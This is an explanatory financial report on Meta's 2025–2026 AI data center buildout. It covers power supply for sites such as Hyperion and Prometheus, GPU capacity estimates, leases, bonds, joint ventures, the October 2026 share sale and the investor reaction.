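In Louisiana, Meta depends on the utility Entergy for power. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the original plan for Hyperion called for three gas plants costing $3 billion. Entergy expects two of them, with a combined 1.5 GW, to be running by the end of 2028, and the third to follow in 2029. Epoch AI bases its opening dates for Hyperion on this schedule. Buildings that were complete in September 2026 could therefore stand empty for two years, although some may open earlier if the existing grid has spare power.

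The larger version of Hyperion needs ten gas plants with more than 7 GW of capacity, according to The Next Web. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* lists 5 GW for the computing equipment, so the plants' capacity is more than 40% higher. The extra presumably covers cooling and leaves a reserve for when a plant breaks down or needs maintenance.

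Meta has also signed large nuclear agreements, but they won't add much power before 2030. In January 2026 it announced deals with Vistra, Oklo and TerraPower for Prometheus. Together they would supply roughly 6 GW, or enough electricity for about 5 million homes according to WOSU's *Meta secures supply of nuclear power to energize AI data centers* (2026).

- **Vistra** will supply 2.1 GW from nuclear plants that already operate in Ohio and Pennsylvania.
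- **Oklo** plans a 1.2 GW group of reactors in Pike County, Ohio, which could start around 2030.
- **TerraPower** would presumably supply most of the remaining 3 GW or so, from reactors it has yet to build.

Buying electricity from an existing plant doesn't add to the supply, though a long contract can give the owner a reason to keep the plant open. The power reaches Meta through the public grid, so Meta still needs a grid connection. Cleanview lists another agreement, a 20-year contract with Constellation Energy, which owns nuclear plants.

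Some of Meta's energy contracts aren't included in its reported commitments. The note on commitments in its SEC filing for the first quarter of 2026 describes clean energy agreements that last three to 25 years and have no minimum purchase, so Meta will pay only for the electricity it buys.

Reserving grid power that Meta doesn't use could be expensive, at least in Ohio. Measured AI reports that the local utility, AEP Ohio, bills data centers for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve. If Meta reserved 500 megawatts and used only 300, it would pay for 425. The rule discourages companies from reserving more power than they need, but it also makes an unfinished or half-empty data center more costly.

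The supply of construction workers is another constraint. Fortune reported that more than 3,700 people were working at Hyperion by February 2026. Meta expects a peak of more than 7,500, according to ConstructConnect's *Meta Expands Louisiana Data Center to 5GW* (2026). Richland Parish is rural, so many workers have to come from elsewhere. El Paso will need more than 4,000 workers at about the same time, and electricians who can work on large data centers are in demand across the industry.

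Meta also needs the consent of local governments, and usually offers them something in return. In Louisiana, it has promised more than $1 billion of improvements to roads, water and wastewater systems. Meta's *One Year In* (2025) reported $875 million in contracts with businesses in the state, and Quartz reported that the total had risen to more than $1.6 billion by July 2026.

However, most of the jobs are temporary. Hyperion will have about 1,000 permanent positions, and El Paso and Alberta about 300 each. Fortune noted in February that such projects can grow too quickly for residents to raise concerns in time, and reported in July that some people close to the Louisiana project were unhappy with it. So far their unhappiness doesn't appear to have slowed Hyperion, which more than doubled in planned size after construction began.

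### How many GPUs can 1 GW support?

One gigawatt can support about 400,000 Blackwell GPUs. The best evidence comes from Prometheus, because Epoch AI estimates both its power use and its computing capacity.

1. Prometheus had 471 megawatts of computing equipment in August 2026, with the capacity of 536,000 of Nvidia's older H100s.
2. Epoch AI believes that the site uses the B300, a Blackwell GPU. By Nvidia's specifications, a B300 does about 2.4 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the site would have about 223,000 of them.
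3. Dividing 471 megawatts by 223,000 gives 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the CPUs, memory and network. A rack of 72 would use about 150 kilowatts.
4. Cooling and electrical losses come on top of that. If they add 20%, the total is about 2.5 kilowatts per GPU.
5. One gigawatt divided by 2.5 kilowatts is 400,000 GPUs, or about 5,600 racks.

This is more power per GPU than the round figure of 2 kilowatts used earlier to compare prices. At this higher figure, two million GPUs would need about 5 GW instead of 4 GW. The table shows how the total changes with other assumptions.

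| Assumption | GPUs per gigawatt | Power for two million |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, with 20% for cooling and losses | 400,000 | 5.0 GW |
| Blackwell, with 10% | 430,000 | 4.6 GW |
| Blackwell, with 30% | 370,000 | 5.5 GW |
| Rubin, if each needs 3 kilowatts before cooling, with 20% | 280,000 | 7.2 GW |

If "millions" means dies, not packages, the minimum purchase would need half as much power.

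Newer GPUs tend to draw more power, so a gigawatt can run fewer of them, but they also do more computation. Epoch AI projects that Hyperion, in Louisiana, will have about 2.2 times as much computing capacity per watt as Prometheus, in Ohio.

Meta's new sites won't have room for two million Nvidia GPUs for some time. Epoch AI expects Prometheus to have 868 megawatts of computing equipment by the end of 2027. If the whole Lebanon site were also open by then, which is optimistic, the two sites could hold about 900,000 Blackwell GPUs. Adding the rest of Prometheus and the first part of Hyperion would bring the total to about 1.5 million by the end of 2028. El Paso could raise it to nearly two million if Meta opened that whole site the same year.

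Even that assumes Meta installs only Nvidia's chips, but Meta also has to find space for AMD's GPUs, its own MTIA chips and ordinary servers. Prometheus and Lebanon together would provide less than 2 GW of the 14 GW that Meta reportedly wants by 2027. Nearly all of the rest would have to come from existing data centers, leased buildings and the cloud.

### Which sites are for training?

Meta hasn't given most of these sites a single purpose. Hyperion has the clearest purpose, since Louisiana Economic Development describes it as Meta's largest AI training cluster. Bloomberg Law reported that Lebanon could support both AI projects and Meta's social media apps.

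The tents at Prometheus lack backup generators, so they look better suited to training models than to choosing ads. A training run regularly saves a copy of the model. If it saves one every 30 minutes, a power cut loses Meta at most 30 minutes of work plus the time it takes to restart. A power cut at a data center used to choose ads could reduce revenue immediately unless another site took over.

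Meta can still use the same GPUs for inference. When a training run ends, engineers can divide the cluster into small groups, each running its own copy of a finished model. Being far from users is a minor problem for a chatbot or an agent, because a signal can cross the United States and return in less than a tenth of a second, while the model may take several seconds to write its answer.

Switching a data center from inference to training is harder than the reverse. Inference can run well with modest connections between racks, but those connections would slow a large training job. If Meta isn't sure how much training it will do, building for training costs more at first but lets it use the data center for either purpose later.

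### Why Meta rents while it builds

Meta rents computers mainly because it can get them sooner. In a follow-up call with analysts in July 2026, Meta (2026) said cloud contracts were the fastest way to add capacity in 2026 and 2027. Cloud companies already have buildings, power and often chips. Li said Meta's own data centers are more efficient and give it more control over the long term, but much of what it is building now won't open for years.

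In August 2025, news organizations reported that Meta had agreed to pay Google more than $10 billion over six years for cloud services. That September, CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out Nvidia GPUs, disclosed a contract with Meta worth up to $14.2 billion through 2031. In November, Nebius, a similar company based in Amsterdam, announced a five-year contract with Meta worth about $3 billion.

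Those three contracts add up to about $27 billion. Meta has signed much more since, including infrastructure contracts in April 2026 that added about $24 billion to its non-cancelable commitments, according to the SEC filing. The filing doesn't list the suppliers or the amount for cloud rental. One of the two rental deals that Meta was close to signing in December was for about 375 megawatts, which could run around 150,000 Blackwell GPUs if that figure includes cooling.

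Meta also leases data centers and fills them with its own servers. This is faster than building from scratch, and it gives Meta more control than renting cloud capacity because Meta chooses the equipment. The servers count as capex when Meta buys them, even though another company owns the building. At Prometheus, for example, the data center company QTS owns one building, and another company, Vantage, is adding three more that Epoch AI expects to open between January and July 2027.

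Meta's leases that had not yet started grew from $182.9 billion at the end of March 2026 to $279.0 billion at the end of June. In July, Meta signed about $68 billion more for data centers due to open in 2027 and 2028, according to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* (2026). Those new leases account for most of the increase to $355.7 billion by the end of September.

A long lease carries a technical risk as well as a financial one. BTW Media pointed out that Meta has to fit future servers into buildings it chose years earlier. A building with plenty of floor space may lack the power or cooling for the next generation of racks. Meta could still use it for less demanding work, but might pay for more space than that work needs.

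Meta rents computing power while it considers selling some of its own. When an analyst asked about this on the July earnings call, Zuckerberg replied that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand". Timing can also explain part of this, because Meta might be short of GPUs in 2026 and have more than it needs in 2028, when several of its large sites open and its rental contracts may still be running.

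### What Meta has decided for 2028

Meta told investors in July that its plans were "geared towards maximizing 2026 and 2027 capacity". For 2028, Meta is securing land and electricity but leaving its chip decisions open. Li said Meta generally values near-term capacity more than later capacity, because it already has uses for the near-term capacity and can't predict later demand as well.

If a gigawatt of capacity costs about $38 billion with servers and $10 billion without them, Meta can prepare the site and put off nearly three-quarters of the cost by waiting to buy the servers. Waiting would also let it buy newer chips. But it would still have to pay the $10 billion, the leases and any minimum charges for electricity, even if the building stays empty. Firm orders for Nvidia's GPUs would also limit how much it can postpone, depending on when they fall due.

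Many of these projects count toward Meta's pledge to spend more than $600 billion in the United States through 2028. The pledge covers Meta's American data centers and its other US business operations, including hiring. SiliconANGLE described it more narrowly, as spending on AI infrastructure.

Meta could come close to $600 billion through capex alone. If it spent $140 billion in 2026 and matched the forecast for industry growth by spending $213 billion in 2027, it would need to spend $247 billion in 2028 to reach the total in three years. American wages and other operating costs also count toward the pledge, so they would lower the 2028 figure, but spending on the Alberta site wouldn't count. The pledge includes capex that Meta was already planning, so adding the $600 billion to its yearly forecasts would count much of that spending twice.

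## How is Meta paying for the buildout?

Meta still pays for most of its capital spending with cash from advertising. In the first three quarters of 2026, its operations produced $96.9 billion in cash, and its capital spending was $85.8 billion. But capital spending exceeded operating cash flow in the third quarter, and Meta increasingly relies on outside investors. It sold $25 billion of bonds in May, has set up joint ventures for two large data centers, and in October began a plan to raise up to $97.5 billion by selling stock.

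### From surplus to shortfall

| Billions of dollars | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | 115.80 | 72.22 | 43.59 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 32.23 | 19.84 | 12.39 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 31.86 | 31.08 | 0.78 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 32.79 | 34.91 | -2.12 |

The third-quarter figures come from EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026). Operating cash flow barely changed during 2026, so free cash flow fell because capex was $15 billion higher in the third quarter than in the first. The market commentator Charlie Bilello noted that the third quarter was Meta's first with negative free cash flow since it went public in 2012, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's First Negative Free Cash Flow Quarter Since Its 2012 IPO* (2026).

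Meta's cash shortfall was larger if dividends and the taxes on employees' share awards are included. Together, these cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter. If they cost about the same in the third, Meta paid out roughly $7.8 billion more than it took in that quarter. Its cash and marketable securities fell by about that much, from $90.3 billion at the end of June to the roughly $82 billion that *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reported in October.

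Meta had already stopped buying back its own shares. It reported spending $22.9 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. The savings equaled 45% of its capex for the first half of 2026. Meta kept paying its dividend, which costs about $1.35 billion a quarter.

The job cuts of May 2026 help much less. If each of the roughly 8,000 employees cost Meta $400,000 a year, the saving would be $3.2 billion, or about 2% of 2026 capex. Some of their pay was in shares, so the cash saving would be smaller. Meta's total expense for share-based pay rose from $9.0 billion in the first half of 2025 to $13.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Paying in shares saves cash, but it leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

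The fourth quarter will probably be worse. Meta expects revenue of $73-76 billion, and operating cash flow has recently been about 52% of revenue, which suggests $38-40 billion in cash from operations. Its capex forecast implies spending of $49-59 billion. Free cash flow would then be between minus $10 billion and minus $21 billion for the quarter, and between about $1 billion and minus $10 billion for the year.

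Phillips pointed out that Meta still has large cash reserves, which don't include the $13.8 billion it had set aside for specific obligations by the end of June, up from $3.2 billion at the end of 2025. But in all three scenarios that Meta's board looked at in May 2026, the company would have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars from outside over the next several years, possibly beginning that fall. EconoTimes found this in an October filing that recounts what managers told the company's advisers.

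That need is plausible. If Meta's capex grows at the rate forecast for the whole industry, it would reach $213 billion in 2027. If operating cash flow grows by 20% to about $163 billion, the shortfall that year would be about $50 billion before dividends. Three such years would add up to about $150 billion.

### Bonds

Meta has borrowed money by selling bonds, which pay investors fixed interest and return their money on a set date. Its long-term debt rose from $28.8 billion at the end of 2024 to $58.7 billion a year later and $83.7 billion in June 2026. Nearly all of the increase came from two bond sales, one for $30 billion in October 2025 and another for $25 billion completed on May 4, 2026 (Meta, 2026).

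Borrowing became more expensive between the two bond sales. The table compares the interest rates, which come from the list of Meta's bond agreements in BamSEC's *Meta Platforms Inc*.

| Length of loan | October 2025 | May 2026 | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.200% | 4.550% | 0.350 |
| 7 years | 4.600% | 4.875% | 0.275 |
| 10 years | 4.875% | 5.250% | 0.375 |
| 20 years | 5.500% | 6.200% | 0.700 |
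| 30 years | 5.625% | 6.300% | 0.675 |

Interest rates in general may have risen, or investors may have seen more risk in lending to Meta. The rates alone don't show which. Interest on the May bonds comes to about $1.4 billion a year, which Meta can easily afford.

The longest of the May bonds run for 40 years, until 2066, and more than half of the money is due in 2046 or later. A server lasts five or six years, so if Meta spent the money on chips, it would still be paying interest on the debt after replacing the chips several times. Such long-term debt makes more sense for land, buildings and power equipment, but Meta pools the money and doesn't have to match each bond to an asset.

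Meta's debt is still modest by most standards. Its operations produced $130 billion of cash in the year to June 2026, and it owed bondholders about eight months' worth of that. But its cash and marketable securities exceeded its long-term debt by only $6.6 billion in June, down from $22.9 billion at the end of 2025. The debt figure also excludes the $355.7 billion of leases that had not yet started in September, which Meta will have to pay much as it pays its bonds.

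### Joint ventures

A joint venture is a company with two or more owners. Meta uses them to get outside investors to pay for data centers that it will then rent. The largest so far is for Hyperion, the campus in Louisiana. Meta set it up in October 2025 with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an American investment firm, and it covers about $27 billion of development costs from before the campus's 2026 expansion. It works like this:

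1. Meta put the land and the unfinished buildings into the venture.
2. Blue Owl's funds took 80% of the venture and put in about $7 billion of cash at the start. Meta kept 20% and received about $3 billion back.
3. A separate company on Blue Owl's side, Beignet Investor, borrowed about $27 billion by selling bonds to the investment manager Pimco and others. Meta is not the borrower.
4. The venture pays for the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections. Meta manages the construction for it.
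5. Meta rents the whole campus when it is ready. The first leases last four years, and Meta can extend them.

Blue Owl's 80% share of the development costs is $21.6 billion. Meta would otherwise have had to record that amount as capex, and it still has to buy the servers.

The assets and debt stay off Meta's balance sheet because Meta concluded that, under accounting rules, it doesn't control the venture. A company has to include a venture like this in its accounts if it directs the activities that matter most to the venture's results and takes a significant part of the gains or losses. Meta's conclusion is open to argument, because it manages the construction, will be the only tenant and carries part of the risk if the campus loses value.

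The short leases also reduce the liabilities Meta has to report. When a lease starts, the tenant records a liability for the rent it expects to pay, but it can leave out optional extensions unless it is reasonably certain to use them. If the rent were $3 billion a year, a four-year lease would add at most $12 billion to Meta's liabilities, while a 20-year lease could add up to $60 billion before discounting future payments.

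Bondholders would not normally lend for more than 20 years against a four-year lease. Meta therefore gave the venture a residual value guarantee, which covers the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta has to pay the difference, up to a cap.

Meta can leave Hyperion, but doing so would probably be expensive. It would be most likely to leave if demand for AI computing collapsed, which is also when the campus would be worth least.

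The arrangement costs more than ordinary borrowing. Beignet's bonds mature in 2049 and pay 6.58%, while Meta's own 20-year bonds from the same month pay 5.5%. On $27 billion, the difference is about $290 million a year. Meta covers the interest indirectly through its rent. In return, it gets more flexibility and reports less debt.

Meta's July 2026 El Paso venture with BlackRock raises the same accounting questions. If BlackRock and its investors own most of it and Meta only rents the site, the buildings and any loans to the venture will stay out of Meta's accounts until the leases begin. Lenders would normally want a long lease or a guarantee like the one at Hyperion, because few other tenants could use a 1 GW data center. Meta would then record the rent and any guarantee payment that became likely.

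Some early spending on such ventures also falls outside capex. Meta's cash flow statement lists payments on assets it plans to sell separately. These came to $775 million in the second quarter of 2025, a few months before the Blue Owl deal, and $556 million in the second quarter of 2026, just before the BlackRock deal. The timing suggests that the money went into Hyperion and El Paso. Meta didn't subtract these payments when calculating free cash flow. Doing so would have reduced free cash flow for the second quarter of 2026 from $784 million to $228 million.

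### The October share sale

On October 26, 2026, Meta announced that it would sell $35 billion of stock right away and up to $60 billion more later (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock to finance AI infrastructure*). It then increased the initial sale to $37.5 billion.

| Part of the plan | Amount | When Meta gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| Class A shares, through a forward sale | $25 billion, up from $22.5 billion at launch | By November 19, 2027 |
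| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | $12.5 billion | When the sale closes |
| Class C shares, through an at-the-market program | Up to $60 billion | Gradually, from 2027 |

Meta sold 40 million Class A shares, its ordinary publicly traded stock, at $625 each, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026).

**A forward sale** fixes the price of new shares now but lets the company deliver them later. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs agreed to supply investors with 40 million Meta shares at once, which the banks could borrow from existing owners. Investors paid for the shares, but none of that money went to Meta at first. Meta has to issue 40 million new shares and deliver them to the banks by November 19, 2027, and the banks can then return any shares they borrowed. Meta receives about $24.9 billion only when it delivers the new shares.

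Meta can settle the forward sale in several installments, so it can take the money as it needs it. The main benefit is protection against a fall in its share price. If the price drops to $450, Meta should still get close to $625 a share, but it would miss out on the gain if the price rose to $800. The sale doesn't help with the bills due in late 2026 unless Meta settles part of it early.

**Mandatory convertible preferred stock** pays a fixed dividend for a few years, then automatically converts into ordinary shares on a set date. Meta sold 250 million units of it, called depositary shares, at $50 each. The underwriters, the banks that manage the sale, could buy another 37.5 million units, worth about $1.9 billion.

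The number of ordinary shares that holders eventually get depends on the share price. As a hypothetical example, suppose the lower limit is $625 and the upper limit is $750:

- At $625 or below, each $50 unit becomes 0.08 of a share. If the price has fallen to $500, that is worth $40, so the investor loses money.
- Between $625 and $750, the unit becomes exactly $50 worth of shares.
- At $750 or above, it becomes 0.067 of a share. If the price has risen to $900, that is worth $60.

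On these terms, Meta would issue between 16.7 million and 20 million shares for the whole $12.5 billion. It gets the cash early and delays the dilution (the reduction in each existing shareholder's stake) for a few years. Unlike with a bond, it never has to repay the money.

**An at-the-market program** lets a company sell new shares on the stock exchange a few at a time, at that day's market price. Selling $60 billion over a year would average about $240 million per trading day. Meta can sell faster when its share price is high and stop when it is low, but it has no guaranteed price.

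Investors asked for about five times as many Class A shares as Meta was selling, according to a Bloomberg report cited by 杨 in *Meta 250亿美元股票发行获5倍超额认购，超半数分配给长期投资者及现有股东*. More than half of the shares went to long-term investors and existing shareholders. The 15 largest buyers took about 70%, an average of almost $1.2 billion each. Demand for the preferred stock was also several times the amount on sale.

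The sale price was 2.7% below the last close before the announcement, a small discount for such a large sale. The shares closed at $620 the next day, slightly below the sale price. The $60 billion program could not have begun by early December, because the Class C shares won't exist until January 2027.

If Meta sold all $97.5 billion of stock at the equivalent of $625 a share, new investors would own about 6% of the company. Phillips described the choice between shares and bonds as dilution versus the added expense and risk of debt. If Meta earned $70 billion a year, the new investors' portion would be about $4 billion, while interest on $97.5 billion of debt at the average rate of the May bonds would be $5.6 billion before tax. Shares look a little cheaper at first, and Meta wouldn't have to pay shareholders anything in a bad year. But if profits doubled, the new investors' portion would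 rise to about $8 billion, while the interest would still be $5.6 billion.

### Why the new shares carry no votes

Class C stock lets Meta sell a large part of the company without weakening Zuckerberg's control. Companies owned by Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, hold 315.8 million Class B shares, which have ten votes each. That is about 12% of Meta's shares but 56.1% of the votes, according to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026). Those companies approved the new class on October 20 without needing any other shareholder's vote.

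The new charter takes effect on January 19, 2027. Within five business days, Meta will give Class A and Class B shareholders one Class C share for each share they hold. This works much like a two-for-one stock split. It raises no money and doesn't change anyone's stake in the company, but it puts billions of Class C shares on the market from the start. Meta hopes this will make them easy to trade and keep their price close to that of Class A. Meta can also use Class C shares to pay employees and buy other companies.

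Zuckerberg's control was not in immediate danger. Selling $60 billion of Class A stock at $625 a share would have reduced those companies' votes only from 56.1% to about 55.2%. Meta would have had to sell around $430 billion to bring them down to 50%. A new class of shares makes much more sense if Meta expects to raise hundreds of billions of dollars, as in the scenarios the board saw in May, than if it needs $60 billion once.

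Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) describes limits on Zuckerberg's sales of the new shares. He and related holders can freely sell 20% of the Class C shares they receive in January, which would be worth roughly $20 billion if each one trades at half the current price of a Class A share. To sell any of the other 80%, they generally have to give up voting power by selling a Class A or Class B share or by converting a Class B share into Class A. The portion they can freely sell rises by 2.5 percentage points every quarter while Zuckerberg works full time as an executive or executive chair. After 32 such quarters, or eight years, he could sell all the Class C shares he received in January without losing any votes.

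A special committee of independent directors unanimously recommended the plan. The plan lets the company raise money more easily but gives other shareholders less influence over how the company spends it.

### When chip suppliers become shareholders

Some of the money is coming from the companies that sell Meta its chips. On October 26, Nvidia agreed to invest $3 billion in Meta's shares, and AMD agreed to invest $1 billion the next day. Both companies and Broadcom, another supplier, had expressed interest in the offering, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could buy Meta shares* (2026). Their interest was non-binding and came to at most $5 billion combined, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Discloses About $35 Billion in Offerings* (2026). If that total includes Nvidia's and AMD's investments, at most $1 billion is left for Broadcom.

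This is circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that buys its products. The supplier may be partly paying for its own sales, which would make demand look stronger than it is. If the customer gets into trouble, the supplier can also lose both the orders and money on its investment. Around 2000, telecom equipment makers such as Lucent lent their customers money to buy equipment and lost a lot of it when many of those customers went bankrupt.

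Nvidia's $3 billion investment is too small to pay for Meta's chips in that way. It is about 2% of Meta's 2026 capex and 7-15% of the $20-42 billion that Meta probably spends with Nvidia in a year. Meta's operations produce that much cash in eight or nine days. Meta could also have sold the shares to someone else, since investors wanted five times as many as it offered. If Nvidia bought Class A shares in the forward sale, Meta may not receive the money until 2027.

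The investment may have affected Meta's choice of supplier even though it was small. Nvidia and AMD both announced their investments together with expanded partnerships, so each may have invested partly to keep a very large customer. AMD's warrant, which gives Meta AMD shares for buying its equipment, could be worth far more. It would be worth $32 billion if those shares trade at $200, so AMD could be funding a large part of Meta's purchases.

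It also gives little information about longer loops that involve other companies. CoreWeave borrows money to buy Nvidia's GPUs and rents them to Meta and others, and Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave. At the end of June 2026, CoreWeave had $35.6 billion of debt, and its net interest expense for the first half of the year was $1.18 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Its lenders rely partly on Meta's contract, worth up to $14.2 billion, for repayment. If Meta rented less when the contract ended, CoreWeave, its lenders and Nvidia could all lose money, even though none of CoreWeave's debt is in Meta's accounts.

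The Bank of England warned about this kind of connection in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this makes trouble in one area more likely to spread, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to sell more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank also said share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI producing the profits investors expect.

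Meta's own bonds are simple, and the $25 billion it issued in 2026 is small next to that total. Hyperion fits the Bank's description better. Meta's long-term debt does not include the $27 billion that Beignet borrowed or Meta's guarantee to the venture.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told CNBC in October that demand for capital was "much greater than the availability of the capital", EconoTimes reported. Meta has had no trouble finding buyers so far, but the $60 billion program depends on its share price in 2027 and later. At a price equivalent to $620 per current share, Meta would have to sell new stock equal to about 3.8% of the company to raise the full amount. If the price were 30% lower, that would rise to about 5.4%.

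## How did investors react to the spending?

Meta's shares fell after four of the five quarterly reports in which it gave or changed its plans for 2026 capital spending. The exception was January 2026, when the shares rose about 10%. Meta's spending forecast that day was about 14% higher than analysts had expected, but its revenue forecast was also unusually strong. Bond investors grew warier during the year, and in October S&P Global Ratings warned that it might lower Meta's credit rating. The shares closed at $620 in late October 2026, about 18% lower than a year earlier.

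### The main dates

Meta publishes its results after the stock market closes, so investors first react in after-hours trading, when few shares change hands. The next day's closing price is usually a better guide to their reaction.

| Date | Spending news | Share price | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2025 | Capex growth to be "notably larger" in 2026 | Down 7.7% after hours, about 11% at the next close | A one-time tax charge of $15.9 billion |
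| January 28, 2026 | First forecast, $115-135 billion | Up about 10% the next day | Strong revenue forecast |
| February 17, 2026 | Nvidia deal | Meta and Nvidia up slightly, AMD down about 4% | None of similar importance |
| April 29, 2026 | Forecast raised to $125-145 billion | Down more than 6% after hours and nearly 10% early the next day | Alphabet and Amazon reported strong cloud growth |
| July 29, 2026 | Low end raised to $130 billion | Down 4.2% after hours | Profit well below forecasts |
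| October 21, 2026 | Low end raised to $135 billion | Up more than 5% after hours, down 7% at the next close | $25 billion penalty, new share class, $825 billion of commitments |
| October 26, 2026 | Share sale and expanded Nvidia deal | From about $642 just before the announcement to $620 just after the sale | Nvidia to invest $3 billion |
| November 5, 2026 | None from Meta | Nasdaq Composite index down 5.5% | Democrats' victory in the midterm elections |

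The after-hours figures come from KPRC's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025), AP (2026), Ortutay (2026), in *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%*, and Gerut. *Meta stock slumps after JPM downgrade, rising capex outweighs solid results* (2026) reports that the stock fell nearly 10% early on April 30. Bloomberg's *Meta Shares Plunge on Rising Concern About AI Spending Spree* (2026) reports that the day's drop was the largest in six months.

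Meta's shares moved by more than 5% on 16 days in the year to October 22, 2026, according to FinancialContent's *Why Meta (META) shares are getting obliterated today* (2026). At most five of those moves came right after quarterly results.

The shares also rose a lot while the capex forecast stayed the same. They closed at $585.61 just before the July results and reached $777.59 in September, a gain of 33%. Meta launched its Muse agent that month, which may have helped. In mid-October the shares rose 3.6% in a day after the research firm Sensor Tower reported that 73% of new Muse users came back the next day, compared with 41% for ChatGPT. (By the end of two weeks, ChatGPT had kept more of its new users than Muse.)

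### Why did investors react differently in January?

Share prices already reflect what investors expect, so an announcement moves prices mainly when it surprises them. The table compares Meta's forecasts with what analysts expected at the time, using the midpoint of each range.

| Results | 2026 capex forecast compared with analysts' | Next quarter's revenue forecast compared with analysts' | Shares |
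|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | At least 4-8% higher (implied) | 0.2% higher | Fell |
| January 2026 | About 14% higher | About 7% higher | Rose |
| April 2026 | 8% higher | The same | Fell |
| July 2026 | Analysts raised theirs by 1.9% afterward | 1% lower | Fell |
| October 2026 | The same | 1% higher | Rose, then fell |

On capex alone, January should have brought the worst fall in Meta's shares, because the middle of its forecast range was $125 billion and analysts had expected about $110 billion. But Meta also forecast first-quarter revenue of $53.5-56.5 billion, above the roughly $51 billion analysts had expected. An extra $4 billion of revenue in a single quarter was good evidence that the advertising business could support more spending.

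In October 2025 and April 2026, Meta again planned to spend more than analysts expected, but its revenue forecasts only matched analysts' estimates. Investors therefore saw higher costs ahead but no new sign of higher sales.

Profit surprises explain less of investors' reaction. Excluding one-time tax items, Meta earned $7.25 a share in the third quarter of 2025, above the $6.72 analysts expected, but its shares fell. In April it reported $10.44 a share against a forecast of $6.67. About $3.10 of that came from a tax benefit, but the rest was still roughly 10% above the forecast, and the shares fell again. Meta clearly missed the forecast only in July, when it reported $6.18 a share against a forecast of $7.19. Legal and severance costs accounted for much of the shortfall.

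Another possible explanation is that investors accept higher capex when it buys more computing power but not when it only covers higher prices. This fits January, when Meta said it was investing more in its AI lab and core business, and April, when it mainly blamed component prices. It doesn't fit October 2025, when Meta said it needed more computing power and the shares had their worst day of the period.

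The April fall was also far too large to reflect only the extra cost in 2026. If Meta was worth about $1.5 trillion at the time, a 6% fall reduced its market value by about $90 billion, nine times the $10 billion increase in the spending forecast. Investors were probably lowering their expectations for later years too.

Revenue forecasts fit investors' reactions best, but five sets of results are too few to prove any explanation, especially since Meta publishes its revenue, profit and capex figures together.

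Alphabet and Amazon, which were also spending enormous sums on AI, reported results on the same day as Meta in April. Their shares rose after hours, partly because their cloud businesses were growing, according to *Meta just bumped its 2026 capex forecast* (Gerut, 2026). *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat* (Moadel, 2026) likewise cites Meta's lack of cloud customers to explain its larger fall in October.

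### What analysts expected Meta to spend

Analysts raised their forecasts for Meta's 2026 capex by almost half in a year.

- **October 2025:** $97 billion, according to FactSet figures reported by KPRC. The article calls this Meta's expected "expenses" for 2026, but Meta's total expenses were already higher than that in 2025, so the figure almost certainly refers to capex.
- **January 2026:** about $110 billion, just before Meta gave its first forecast.
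- **April 2026:** $125.26 billion, as compiled by the investment bank Jefferies.
- **October 2026:** about $140 billion, according to Visible Alpha.

These averages come from different groups of analysts, so small differences between them mean little, but analysts clearly kept underestimating Meta's spending until October, when its forecast matched theirs. The capex forecast was therefore probably not the main reason for the fall that month.

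### What happened on October 21 and 22?

A single day's share price can't measure the effect of capital spending, as the swing in Meta's shares in October shows. They rose more than 5% on the evening of October 21, to around $733, but fell to about $649 by the next day's close. Meta lost more than $124 billion of market value that day, according to *Meta loses $124bn in value* (Ingham, 2026).

When the shares were rising, Meta had already published its results, its new capex forecast and its plan for non-voting shares. News of the $25 billion New Mexico penalty had come out hours earlier. Investors already knew these important facts, so none of them can easily explain the fall by itself, though investors may have needed the night to work through them.

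The $25 billion penalty also looks too small to explain the drop in Meta's value. Even if investors had expected Meta to pay nothing, the penalty would account for only a fifth of the loss. Some investors might even have been relieved, since Gerut reported that the number of violations the jury found could have led to a penalty of nearly $220 billion.

FinancialContent reported that Meta's shares lost their early gains as investors learned from its quarterly filing that the company had about $825 billion in future commitments, up from nearly $700 billion in July. The filing also disclosed that Meta might need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars, starting as soon as that fall.

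Steve Sosnick, chief market analyst at the brokerage Interactive Brokers, said investors saw the non-voting shares as a "backdoor" for issuing more stock, according to KSL's *Meta's credit risk indicator hits record high on increased AI spending plan*. Meta announced its share sale four days later.

Meta's board had agreed to give Zuckerberg non-voting shares. If California introduced a tax on billionaires, he could sell them to pay it without losing voting power. In return, he promised to stay in California for eight years. Brad Erickson, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, saw the agreement as a sign of the board's support for Zuckerberg, who many people think created much of Meta's value.

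Shares of many other technology companies also fell. The Nasdaq Composite lost 2.6% that day, although most US stocks rose, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). An index of chip companies fell nearly 6% after Lam Research, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, warned that shortages would delay its shipments. High interest rates and rising oil prices also worried investors.

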